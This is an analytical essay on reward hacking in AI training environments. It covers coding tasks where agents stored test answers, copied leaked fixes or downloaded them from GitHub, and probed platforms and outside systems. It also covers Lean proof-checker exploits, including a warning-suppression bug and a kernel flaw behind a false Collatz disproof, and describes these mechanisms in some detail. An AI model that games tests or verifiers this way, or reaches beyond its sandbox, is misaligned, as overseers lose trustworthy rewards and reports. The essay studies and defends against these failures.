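One Avalon-M1 task was to write a C compiler. The container deliberately included the test programs, and it included the GCC compiler because the agents' compilers needed it to assemble and link their output. To stop agents from storing the right answers, the designers also graded each submission on copies of the test programs with different names and spacing. One agent ran GCC on the test programs, saved the outputs in a table, and looked them up by a method that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. After Zarov and colleagues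 altered the programs more deeply, for example by adding redundant parentheses, the table missed 98.6% of them. They consider new test programs for every submission the complete fix.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, first released in June 2026, Rajan measured how loose such tests are. The study used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in Python projects. Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests and part of the project's own repair, and had it try to write a patch, or code change, that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the project's repair on the same 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the repair in 22.4% of the tasks. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over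 three runs was 57.8%.

These rates describe the tests more than the agents, because an agent in training normally sees neither the tests nor the repair. Some of the differences are harmless. If we count only differences on inputs the bug report mentions, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. Comparing each patch with the real repair was also essential, because when Rajan hid the repair from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the correct fix.

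Rajan also examined sessions used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept these sessions because the tests passed. Of the 873 that Rajan checked, 19.4% ended with code that behaved differently from the correct fix on a case in the bug report. A language model reviewed those and judged 60, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. The figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% when its judgments are combined with a second model's, depending on how strict the rule for combining them is. No person labelled any of the fixes, and the sessions came from 12 repositories that Rajan had not picked at random. The same method gave a rate of 5.4% in a second training set. One of the wrong fixes checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table.

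Comparing programs on a few inputs can show that they differ, but not that they always agree. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every patch whether it behaves like the correct repair on all inputs. A weaker reward language would not change this, because the undecidable question is about the agent's program, and the reward program only reads the test results.

Stricter tests can also reject good work. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of those tests failed on the correct repair. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a search for tests that are too lenient or too strict. An agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent reads the attempts and looks for passing solutions that seem wrong and failing ones that seem right. Xiaomi also added a grader that ranks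 passing solutions by quality. In comparison runs without this grader, the model increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors or loosened validation to pass the tests.

### Answers left in the environment

In other cases the agent passes because it can read the answer. This was the most widespread reward hack that Zarov and colleagues found. In 60 environments, the agent received part of the reference solution, most often through feedback, data attached to a result or an error message. SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of repair tasks, returned the names of the hidden tests after every failed submission.

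Other environments leaked solutions through the repository's history. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from MiMo, the finished code was still on the main branch. Zarov and colleagues rebuilt the repositories so that agents could not reach anything after the base commit, but some agents then used the network instead. In one audit of OpenSWE, another collection of repair tasks, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

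Better tests cannot catch this, because a correct repair passes whether the agent worked it out or copied it. The problem is that the environment offered an easier route to the reward than the one the designers meant to train.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the reward can come from such routes. In an early training run, agents exploited leaked reference code in 12.33% of all feature-building sessions and in 42.84% of the sessions that earned a reward. At most 29% of sessions therefore earned any reward, and at most about 16% did so without exploiting an identified leak. The agents found the code in places such as build folders and a package manager's caches. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they identified.

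Their training method shows why even a rare discovery matters. The model attempts each task eight times, and each attempt receives an advantage, a number that determines whether training makes its actions more or less likely. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other seven rewards)/7.

Suppose seven honest attempts fail and one copies a leaked answer. The copying attempt gets an advantage of 1 and each honest attempt gets −1/7, so training favours copying and discourages honest attempts. The sampling method that Zhang and colleagues use could make this worse. Among tasks that the model has solved at least once, the method gives the most weight to those solved in two of the latest eight attempts. A task that is too hard to solve honestly would therefore get the maximum weight if two of those attempts found a leaked answer.

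Xiaomi's engineers saw the same tendency in early experiments. They removed later commits, build leftovers and caches. They also restricted the network and had an agent search repeatedly for remaining leaks. They report that the share of sessions with a confirmed hack then stayed below 2% throughout the final run. Each training step used 25,088 sessions, so 2% would be about 500 per step. The 2% figure also excludes any hacks the audits missed. The leaky MiMo tasks that Zarov and colleagues found may not be the ones Xiaomi trained on, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict.

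Agents also look for answers that are not there. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, and ran each model three times per task. The container had no network access, the repositories held no later commits, and the agents could read the code but not change it. Nearly every model still searched for the answer at some point. Agents typically tried to solve the task first. When they got stuck, they looked for later commits, then deleted data in git's internal storage, then copies elsewhere on the disk. At least one model searched for the answer on every task except two, which were both easy. One of these was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice.

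Gui's definition of an attempt is broad enough to include listing the installed libraries, which an engineer might do for ordinary reasons. For example, the only behaviour flagged in Claude Opus 4.8 was checking the installed packages during a task about a failed build, and Gui accepts that this was normal work. Gui believes that models learned to search in training environments that leaked. The figures from Zhang and colleagues make this plausible, but Gui did not examine how any of the models were trained.

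*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that separates the effect of the environment from that of the reward. The experiment kept the reward functions of text games such as Wordle unchanged but added a simulated file system containing either the hidden solution or the game's source code with a bug in it. Twelve models played up to three games in a row. On average, they read the hidden solution in 12.7% of these series and exploited the bug in 34.8%. Individual models ranged from 0% to 56.3% for the solution and from 8% to 50% for the bug.

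None of these hacks was possible before the researchers added the files, so a check of the reward function would have given the same result for the safe and unsafe versions. In separate tests with five of the models, hacking became more common as the games got harder, which agrees with Gui's findings. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Because the researchers planted opportunities to hack in these games, the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents hack real coding tasks.

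### Scoring code within the agent's reach

The verifier has to examine what the agent built, and the easiest place to do that is the container where the agent built it. If the agent can change the files or tools the verifier uses, it can choose its own label. This fault is in the interface between the reward and the environment.

The Avalon-M1 agents had administrator rights inside their containers and could rewrite almost any file, including the compilers and system libraries. One test runner read the reward from a file that an agent could have written. A cap on the total reward would not have helped, because the agent could have collected the full reward of 1 without doing any work.

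Another Avalon-M1 task was to write a version of the database Redis in the programming language Rust. One submission was a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. Two faults allowed this. The tests checked the server's replies but not the language it was written in. The verifier was also supposed to run the submission in isolation, but the isolation tool could not start inside the container, so the verifier silently ran the program with full access. Zarov and colleagues now check the source code and the build to confirm that a program is written in the required language.

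Zhang and colleagues protect their tests by restoring the original files before grading. Zarov and colleagues go further and trust nothing inside the container, only the software that isolates it, the server that runs the environment, and services outside both. In 25 environments, they saw agents probing the platform instead of working on the task, for example by trying to shut down system processes. They found no case in which an agent obtained credentials.

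In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation reached the systems of an outside company. METR, which evaluates AI models, judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

### What a restricted reward language would have caught

Some of the Avalon-M1 faults were in the scoring rules, where a restricted language is most useful. In one type of fault, the reward grew with the number of tool calls. A reward machine for such a rule has a cycle that gives reward, which Bellman–Ford would find. In another type, the environment graded repeat submissions after the agent had finished. The fix was a latch that allows one final result per session. A reward machine enforces the same limit when no transition leaves its accepting state.

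A third example needs some arithmetic. Agents had to write software that accepts valid cryptographic data and rejects invalid data. If v is the share of valid items that a program accepts and w is the share of invalid items that it rejects, its score for each group of items was proportional to v × w. A program that accepts everything has v = 1 and w = 0, so it scores nothing, as the designers presumably intended. But a program that ignores the data and accepts each item with probability p has, on average, v = p and w = 1 − p. Its expected score is proportional to

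p(1 − p),

which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2. Flipping a coin therefore earns a quarter of the credit. In a simulation, Zarov and colleagues found that a coin-flipping program would score about 12,200 points, eight times as much as their partial but genuine implementation. One of their remedies for such faults is to score v + w − 1 instead, which is zero on average for every value of p.

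If designers write scoring formulas using only addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers, a program can find this flaw before training. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any statement in that language is true. The designer still has to think of the statement to check, such as "no value of p gives a guesser a positive score".

Other constant-answer faults depend on the choice of tests. In a graphics-driver task, the expected result was a failure report in 93% of the visible cases of one type. The three highest scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, and a driver that always reported failure earned about 80% of each. The best honest driver scored 0.37. Analyzing the scoring formula would not reveal this fault, but designers can run a few trivial programs through the tests before training to check that they score close to zero.

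For each type of fix, the table shows how many repositories Zarov and colleagues applied it to at least once. For repeat submissions, it shows how many environments adopted the latch, whether or not an agent had ever exploited them.

| Fault | Repositories | Where it lay | Could a restricted reward language have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers shown to the agent | 60 | Environment | No |
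| Solutions in files, history or on the network, or graders that trust writable files | 14 | Environment, or its join with the reward | No |
| Programs that hand the work to a forbidden tool | 15 | Tests, and tools left in the container | No |
| Stored answers to public tests | 2 | Tests | No |
| Constant answers that score well | 16 | Tests or scoring formula | Only where the formula was at fault |
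| Badly designed rewards | 11 | Mostly the reward program | In some cases, such as pay per tool call |
| Repeat submissions graded again | 48 | Reward program | Yes |

The categories overlap, so adding up the rows would not give the share of faults that a restricted language would have prevented. Still, the counts show that leaked answers affected many more repositories than badly designed rewards did.

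Simple reward rules have other advantages. Some of Xiaomi's security tasks ask the agent to reproduce a known bug. The reward depends on whether the error's type and location match those in a standard error report. Xiaomi's engineers chose this rule over an AI judge, which gave different verdicts on the same submission, and over a comparison with the patched program, which failed when the patch was incomplete. The rule gives the same verdict every time and takes almost no compute.

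A designer could also try to make the reward program handle leaked answers, by adding a proposition *copied* and a state that never gives reward, which the machine enters as soon as *copied* becomes true. The machine would be tiny and easy to check. Xiaomi's system similarly sets the reward to zero when its grader confirms that a solution depended on a leaked answer. But something has to work out whether *copied* is true from a long record of commands, and Xiaomi uses a language model for this. It is also hard to define what counts as copying. Gui counts an agent as honest when it browses a project's history with a routine command, even if later commits appear, or when it remembers the fix from its training data.

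## Is a machine-checked proof a safe reward?

In a theorem-proving environment, the agent submits a text, and a small program decides whether it proves the theorem. The reward machine is the same as for a coding task, with the proposition *proved* in place of *passed*. But logicians have defined exactly what counts as a proof, whereas nobody has exactly defined a good bug fix. If the layers beneath the reward can be restricted in any environment, they should be restrictable in this one.

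### A large front end and a small kernel

The most popular tool for this kind of training is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (software for writing and checking mathematical proofs). In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair (a, b), where a proves A and b proves B. A proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes the pair (a, b) and returns (b, a). Lean computes the function's type and accepts the proof because the type matches the statement. It would reject a function that returned (a, b), because that function has the wrong type.

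Lean's kernel makes this check. Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that type checking under Lean's full rules is undecidable, so the kernel uses a stricter, decidable procedure that rejects some expressions the full rules allow. If the kernel is programmed correctly, an agent may miss a reward for a valid proof, but it cannot get one for an invalid proof.

People usually write proofs using short commands called tactics, such as one that solves problems in linear arithmetic, and Lean's front end turns these into a complete expression. The front end also includes the parser and any metaprograms, which are Lean programs that run while Lean reads a file and can change how it reads the rest. The front end is much larger than the kernel, and any user can add to it, but it should not need to be trusted, because the kernel rejects a faulty expression built by a faulty tactic. Tactics therefore don't need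 to be part of the trusted base, which is the code and hardware that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

A verifier still has to check which statement the kernel accepted. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion among Lean users started by Jiang (2025), David Xu redefined the square root symbol so that √x meant x, and Lean accepted a one-word proof that 2 = √2. The proof was valid because the statement the kernel received was really 2 = 2. Xu's trick fails if the verifier keeps its own copy of the theorem and compares it with the submitted one after Lean has translated both.

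The verifier must also check which axioms a proof uses. Lean has three standard ones. Writing *sorry* in an unfinished proof fills a gap with an extra axiom that proves anything. Another command, *native_decide*, runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the answer without the kernel repeating it. Proofs that use it depend on the compiler and on any library code they run, so the trusted base is much larger.

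Faults in that code can be serious. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 apparently accepting a very short proof of the theorem, whose real proof is famously long. The error was in a low-level function for cutting up strings, not in the kernel, and the security firm had found it while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

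At the end of April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained partly by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, in versions with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek reported that the model had solved 49 of the 657 problems in PutnamBench, a collection based on an American university mathematics competition, far more than any earlier system.

The next day Wang Jingting pointed out in Jiang's discussion that both example proofs in the paper's appendix used a tactic called *apply?* and did not seem to prove anything difficult. *apply?* searches Lean's library for a result that would finish the proof. If it finds none, it lists suggestions and fills the gap with *sorry*. Lean normally warns about this, but the warning could disappear in the version DeepSeek used, 4.9.0 from the previous July.

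Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reproduced the problem in a three-line "proof" of False, which is never true, and traced how it happened.

1. *apply?* fills the gap with a placeholder that tells Lean someone has already reported an error. In fact, nobody has.
2. Another line in the proof causes a genuine error, because it mentions a type whose level in Lean's hierarchy of types is unclear. Lean stops before it adds the theorem to its records.
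3. The message for this second error contains the placeholder, so Lean suppresses the message as a repeat.
4. Lean never reaches the later step that warns about *sorry*.

The user sees no error or warning, but the kernel never accepted these proofs, so Lean has no theorem. According to Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous version of the model, that version's checker relied on Lean's messages, and the new version probably used the same method. Under this method, a proposition counted as proved if Lean reported no problems.

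Several standard checks also missed the problem. One of them reruns the kernel on everything in the compiled file, but the theorem was not in that file.

| Check, on Lean 4.9.0 | Result for the false proof |
|---|---|
| Code editor | No errors or warnings |
| Building the project | Success |
| lean4checker, which reruns the kernel | Success |
| Listing the theorem's axioms | Unknown theorem |
| An autograder written for students' homework | Theorem not found in submission |
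| SafeVerify, which compares a proof with a reference statement | Theorem not found in submission |

The bottom three checks work because they look up the theorem by name. Kim Morrison argued in Zhu's discussion that anyone building an AI pipeline or a grader should make sure to check this way themselves. Jason Rute replied that Lean should provide a robust, easy-to-use tool, because otherwise people would not bother to check. Both points seem right, since DeepSeek could have caught the fault with one extra line, but few users knew they needed it.

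Lean users identified three false proofs. Two were the PutnamBench examples in the appendix, which came from the smaller model. The third was among 439 proofs that DeepSeek had released for miniF2F, a set of 488 school and competition problems. It was in the validation half, so the headline score on the test half, 217 out of 244, did not change. George Tsoukalas, who runs the PutnamBench leaderboard, later checked all 49 submitted proofs with SafeVerify, and they all passed.

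DeepSeek's updated paper acknowledges that the smaller model used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, and reports that the larger model did not. One participant in Jiang's discussion doubted the claim about the larger model, because the update also lowered one of that model's miniF2F results from 18 solved problems to 17 and removed the false proof from the released files.

Zhu first thought that the model had found the bug by chance, but then noticed that it kept using a function for the sizes of infinite sets in unrelated problems. That function triggers the second error the exploit needs. Rute asked why the model had not used the exploit on every problem if the exploit could prove anything. Leni Aniva suggested that the model had not been trained for long enough. This is plausible, but the released proofs do not show how often the exploit earned a reward during training.

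A change in Lean 4.13.0 had removed this version of the bug before DeepSeek released its model. Zhu found and reported a related version that still worked, and Morrison announced a fix two days later.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 the kernel itself turned out to have a flaw. The Collatz conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. This is a reachability question about a system with two rules, and nobody has settled it in nearly a century. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to disprove it, with no gaps and no extra axioms.

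The file exploited the way Lean's kernel handles types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates the definition of such a type into a simpler one and checks the result, but it did not check parts of the original that the translation left out. A metaprogram could put a meaningless expression in one of those parts and use it to prove False, from which any statement follows. Lean's front end did check those parts, but a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel.

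The checks that would have helped DeepSeek do not help here, because the theorem was present, its statement was correct, and it used no suspicious axioms. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the flaw to prove that 0 = 1 with the kernel on its strictest setting. The exploit also worked through comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be intended to deceive. Comparator runs the submission in isolation and passes only the finished expressions to the kernel. This stops the submitted code from interfering with the check, but comparator still relies on the kernel to check those expressions correctly.

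A second kernel should protect against this, but a recent version of one, nanoda, also accepted Kumar's proof. Lean (2026) lists nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, among several independent kernels, and notes that disagreements between kernels expose bugs. According to the Lean team's explanation, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda did check the part that the main kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept some meaningless expressions. Kumar's file put one of those expressions in the skipped part. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the Lean team learned of the other one, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the main one because its developers had copied that part of the design.

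Requiring a second kernel to accept each proof makes it harder for an agent to find a false proof that earns reward. How much harder depends on which bugs the two kernels have, and cannot be calculated by multiplying their error rates. If each kernel accepts one false proof in a thousand and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one randomly chosen false proof in a million. But an agent in training does not choose proofs at random, because each reward makes it more likely to produce proofs that both kernels accept.

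Kiran Gopinathan traced the false disproof to the kernel on 28 July, three days after Kumar published it, and reduced it to a short proof of False. The Lean team pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. The release notes date the corrected version, 4.32.2, to the same day (Lean, 2026). Brossard contradicts them, writing on 2 August that no stable release had the fix yet.

### What the AI contributed

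The Lean team's account, as skybrian quotes it, describes the file as "produced with AI assistance", and the release notes credit Kumar with discovering the bug. Kumar told the team that the timing of the two bugs was probably a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. This suggests that the model helped with the part of the exploit that got past nanoda. None of these accounts divides the work between Kumar and the model, or describes the file as a result of training a model against Lean. The evidence does not establish that a model set out to solve a famous problem and cheated when it got stuck, though accounts of the episode can give that impression.

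There is clearer evidence that an AI helped find a different kernel bug, which Lean fixed on 22 July. Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding it "with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol", an OpenAI model. An attacker could use that bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, expects more such discoveries. Brossard quotes him saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

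### A bet on the next false proof

Later in 2026 two specialists in formal methods, one of them an experienced Lean metaprogrammer, bet $256 on what such models will do. One predicts that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, that at least two experienced Lean programmers will discuss it, and that people will take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. A bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement would count.

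Both bettors expect models to keep finding bugs in Lean and using them to cheat, but they disagree about how quickly experts would notice. The bettor who predicts a long delay argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train on proofs, that reinforcement learning regularly produces cheating, and that nobody can guarantee that software is secure. A model trained until it can get past both the kernel and a company's monitoring might also be able to deceive many people.

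The metaprogrammer thinks such exploits are brittle. Writing out the faulty definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean code immediately produces an error, because the front end checks what the kernel missed. Comparator also leaves investigators with a file of expressions they can examine without running the attacker's code. But the metaprogrammer worries about exploits hidden in very large proofs, since a language model can write far more code than people can read.

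In a later exchange, the bettor who predicts a delay did not count the Collatz file as a success for this side. Kumar had used it playfully to help launch a company, and anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it cheated. But reviewers had a good reason to look, because a valid proof would have settled a famous problem. During training, a model may write many thousands of proofs of unremarkable statements, most of which nobody reads. The metaprogrammer could therefore win the bet while a false proof earned rewards unnoticed for weeks. The bet does not measure how soon an automatic check catches the exploit, which is what matters for training.

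### Faults in a small trusted base

As in the coding environments and simulators, the reward rule was exact and the faults were in the code beneath it. The Lean team described the kernel flaw as an error in the implementation, not in the underlying theory. But that theory is a written description of the intended machine, which hide-and-seek lacked, so there was no argument about whether a proof of 0 = 1 was a bug or a clever strategy.

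Having little code to examine also helps. Gopinathan could reduce the false disproof to a few lines and point to one missing check, whereas the Avalon-M1 audit led to fixes in more than a hundred repositories. A kernel fix protects every project that installs it, but a fix to one coding environment usually leaves the others unchanged.

The developers can also turn each discovery into a permanent test. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* gives every kernel a small file with the same kind of flaw as the Collatz proof, and a correct kernel must reject it. A company that had trained a model against the faulty kernel could also run every stored proof through the repaired one to find any that no longer passed. This would correct its records, but the model would still have learned from the false rewards.

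Small kernels still have bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* discusses the Collatz case and points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. To make the kernel do less, a Lean developer is working on a tool that translates complicated type definitions into simpler ones outside the kernel, so that a simpler checker can verify the result. The lean4lean project aims to prove that a kernel follows Lean's rules, but the part covering the definitions behind the Collatz bug is not yet finished.

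### When the theorem is wrong

Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. Suppose a designer wants a theorem about whole numbers between 5 and 7 but mistakenly writes "greater than 7 and less than 5". No number satisfies both conditions, so an agent can prove any claim about all numbers that satisfy them. The proof would be correct, and every kernel should accept it.

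DeepSeek's updated paper gives a real example: the model exploited contradictory assumptions in a problem from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. Wrong statements also changed the company's main PutnamBench result, which the *apply?* bug had not affected. Tsoukalas found that errors made two of the 49 solved problems much easier than the originals. After DeepSeek received the corrected versions, its score fell to 47.

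A mistake can also make a theorem false, so that no honest agent can earn the reward. Joseph Myers pointed out in Jiang's discussion that these errors matter more as models improve, because a benchmark where 10% of the statements are wrong cannot reliably compare models that solve 80% or 90% of it. Tsoukalas found the two PutnamBench errors, which no kernel could have found, by reading the formal proofs alongside informal ones.

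## Can the environment be written in a restricted language?

Most of the physics engines, games, containers and proof checkers that agents have exploited were written in general-purpose languages. A designer could instead write the environment in a language about as weak as the reward machine's, and have a computer search the environment and reward machine together. Such languages already exist, mostly for describing games and for verifying hardware and control software. Reachability is decidable in only some of them, and those may describe too little of the world to be useful.

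### A hole in the box-and-door grid

A model checker is a program that takes a formal description of a system and a property, and systematically checks whether the system has the property. According to Krishna and Trivedi (2015), in *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, industry has used model checkers on systems such as hardware circuits, communication protocols and device drivers.

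PRISM is a widely used model checker for systems that involve chance. In its basic form, every variable has a declared finite range, and every rule consists of a condition, the possible changes to the variables, and the probability of each change. The box-and-door task needs five variables: the agent's column and row, the box's column and row, and the state of the reward machine. As before, there are 1,260 arrangements of the agent and box, each combined with three machine states, for a total of 3,780 states.

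Now suppose that, because of a mistake in the grid code, when the agent pushes a box in a corner against the wall, the box leaves the grid and the agent steps into the corner. With the box gone, the agent can be in any of 36 cells and the machine in any of three states, which adds 36 × 3 = 108 states and brings the total to 3,888.

The labelling function now has to handle a missing box. Suppose its programmer wrote it for levels with several boxes, so it emits *mark* whenever every box on the grid is on a mark. That condition is true when no boxes are left, so the function emits *mark*. We'll use the corrected reward machine, which gives a reward only if the last label contains both *mark* and *door*.

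The search starts from the opening position, tries all four actions, records every new state, and repeats until no new states appear. It examines at most 3,888 × 4 = 15,552 transitions. Infinitely many runs earn the reward, because the agent can always waste a move by walking into a wall. The program therefore lists the situations in which the agent gets the reward and the shortest run to each. The agent is always at the door when it gets the reward, so only the box can differ, which leaves exactly two situations.

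| Where the box is when the agent is paid | Shortest run | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| On the mark | right, right, right, up, right, right | 6 |
| Off the grid | right, right, right, right, up, right, down, down, up, up | 10 |

In the ten-move run, the agent pushes the box across the mark to the right-hand wall, walks round it, pushes it down into the corner and out, and returns to the door. With a discount factor of 0.9, this run is worth about 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the intended one, so a well-trained agent would take the intended route. A designer watching that agent would never discover the loophole.

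The hole matters more if the box can start elsewhere. If the box starts at (3, 1), against the bottom wall, the agent cannot get it onto the mark but can still collect the reward in eight moves by sliding it into the corner and out. The same is true wherever the box starts along an outer wall. There are 20 such cells and 35 positions for the agent, so in 700 of the 1,260 possible starting arrangements the agent can collect the reward only by using the hole. A designer who randomised the starting positions, as people often do to make agents more adaptable, would be training the agent to use the hole.

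The designer can either close the hole or make the labelling function check that the box is still there. A new search will then find only one rewarded ending.

PRISM can also calculate probabilities. Suppose each move has a 10% chance of failing, and a failed move changes nothing. The query Pmax=? [F<=6 "paid"] computes the highest probability, over all policies, of getting paid within six moves. All six moves must succeed, so the probability is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With seven moves, one may fail, and the probability rises to 85%.

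### Languages for board games

Researchers at Stanford University developed the Game Description Language (GDL) for competitions in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it. The rules are logical statements about what is true in a position, which moves are legal and how moves change the position.

In 2014 Abdallah Saffidine proved that GDL is Turing-complete. In his proof, each game position represents a configuration of a Turing machine, and the player can win exactly when the machine accepts its input. Therefore no algorithm can decide for every GDL game whether it can be won, or even whether its description is well formed. Saffidine also proposed a stricter limit on recursion, which removes Turing-completeness and makes these questions decidable. Checking whether a game obeys the limit is as easy as checking its syntax. In a collection of more than 500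 games from past competitions, every syntactically correct game already obeyed it, so none of those games needed Turing-completeness.

Decidable questions can still take a lot of time or memory to answer. Bonnet and Saffidine's *On the Complexity of General Game Playing* studies fragments of GDL with different combinations of features. For one-player games, the difficulty ranges from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, to EXPSPACE, where the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the description. For games with several players, it goes up to 2EXPTIME, where the running time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a description of length n. For n = 10, this is 2¹⁰²⁴, the number of possible contents of the Atari's memory.

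*Regular Boardgames* (2017) uses regular expressions, the same formalism that limits reward machines. A move is a sequence of small steps, such as going to the next square, checking what is on it and placing a piece, and a regular expression describes which sequences are legal. The language can express every finite game without chance or hidden information. Finding the legal moves can still be hard, and for some games this is unavoidable. In international draughts, a player must make the capture that takes the most pieces, so checking that a capture is legal means ruling out any that takes more. This problem is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for it.

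A successor, *Regular Games* (2025), adds chance and hidden information. In this language, deciding whether the first player has any legal move is EXPSPACE-complete, because a short description can define an enormous position. For example, one line can declare a table indexed by the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions, which has over a billion entries. Positions stay at a manageable size if the designer limits how many indices a table can have.

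### Video games

A board-game language is awkward for arcade games, where many objects move at once and collide. In *Towards a Video Game Description Language*, Ebner, Levine and colleagues complained that tic-tac-toe takes three pages of GDL. They also wrote that no existing language could faithfully describe even simple Atari-style games, with details such as the physics of Lunar Lander or how the frog rides a log in Frogger.

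VGDL, the language Ebner and colleagues propose, describes a game with a map drawn in text characters, a list of objects, and rules for what happens when two objects collide. A box could inherit its movement from a built-in type, and a single line could specify that a missile destroys an invader. Designers can add to the language at any time by supplying what Ebner and colleagues call "encapsulated implementations", pieces of ordinary code that are each referred to by a short name.

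This makes VGDL descriptions short and readable, but it doesn't make the environment checkable. A line that gives an object gravity or friction is only as safe as the code it refers to. If that code checks for overlapping objects once per tick, a missile that moves 10 pixels per tick can skip over a wall 4 pixels thick, and the VGDL description wouldn't show this. Collisions can also create new objects. Unless the code limits how many, the number of states may be infinite, as with the Goombas in the Mario levels.

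To support checking, a language needs restricted semantics as well as restricted syntax. VGDL restricts only its syntax, which is reasonable for its purpose of letting people and programs invent new games easily.

### Planning with numbers

Many environments contain quantities such as fuel, money or stock. Planning languages describe these with numeric variables, and describe actions by their conditions and effects. In simple numeric planning, an action's conditions are linear inequalities, and its effects add or subtract fixed amounts from the variables. For example, a delivery trip might require at least two litres of fuel, use two litres, and add one parcel to the total delivered.

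Even these modest rules can be too powerful. Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that planning with numeric variables is undecidable in general, and remains so under severe restrictions. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) explains that the proof uses numeric variables as the registers of the two-counter machine and true-or-false variables to record which instruction comes next. A planning problem can even express the Collatz conjecture, the subject of the false Lean proof.

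Helal and Lakemeyer proved that planning is decidable when the only variables are two numeric ones. Adding either a true-or-false variable or a third numeric variable makes it undecidable.

One of Helal and Lakemeyer's examples has two actions, which we can read as making a brick and laying one. The agent can make a brick at any time before it lays the first one, and it can lay a brick whenever it has one in stock. The stock can be any size, so there are infinitely many states, and a search that visited them one at a time would never finish. Their algorithm handles a whole arithmetic progression at once, such as "no bricks laid and 0, 1, 2, 3 or more in stock". They prove that for two variables such a search always ends.

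The simplest remedy is to give every number a maximum, as PRISM does. If fuel and parcels are counted in whole numbers, a truck with a 100-litre tank and at most 50 parcels has only 101 × 51 = 5,151 combinations of the two. Another remedy is to let actions raise or lower a quantity by an unspecified amount. The quantity then cannot serve as a counter, and planning is decidable again, but planners cannot use the model to check whether the fuel will last.

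### Motion in continuous time

For robots and physics engines, time and position vary continuously. The standard formal model is the hybrid automaton, which combines discrete modes with quantities that change continuously inside each mode. A thermostat has two modes, heating on and heating off, and the temperature follows a different equation in each.

Timed automata are the simplest useful kind. Their only continuous quantities are clocks, which all run at the same speed and which a transition can reset to zero. Kamireddy (2018), in *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis*, gives the example of a lamp with one button. The first press turns it on dimly and starts a clock. If the second press comes within five seconds, the lamp becomes bright, and the next press turns it off. If the second press comes later, it turns the lamp off.

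The clock has infinitely many possible readings, but the lamp responds the same way to a press at 2.1 seconds as to one at 3.7. A program only has to distinguish readings below five, exactly five and above five. With three modes, that makes nine states. With several clocks, the program also has to track which will reach its next whole number first, but there are still finitely many cases, so reachability for timed automata is decidable.

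*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) shows how far decidability extends beyond clocks. In a rectangular automaton, each quantity changes at a rate within a fixed range, which can differ between modes. The water in a tank might rise at 1 to 3 centimetres per second when a valve is open, and fall at 2 to 4 when it is closed. The automaton is initialised if every transition that changes a quantity's range of rates also resets that quantity to a value in a fixed range. Reachability in initialised rectangular automata is decidable and PSPACE-complete, as it is in the robust systems discussed earlier.

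The tank breaks the reset rule because real water does not jump to a new level when someone turns a valve. The designer can still satisfy the rule if the valve only ever switches at known levels. For example, if the valve always opens at exactly 10 centimetres, the designer can specify that the level resets to 10 at that moment, which changes nothing because the level is already 10.

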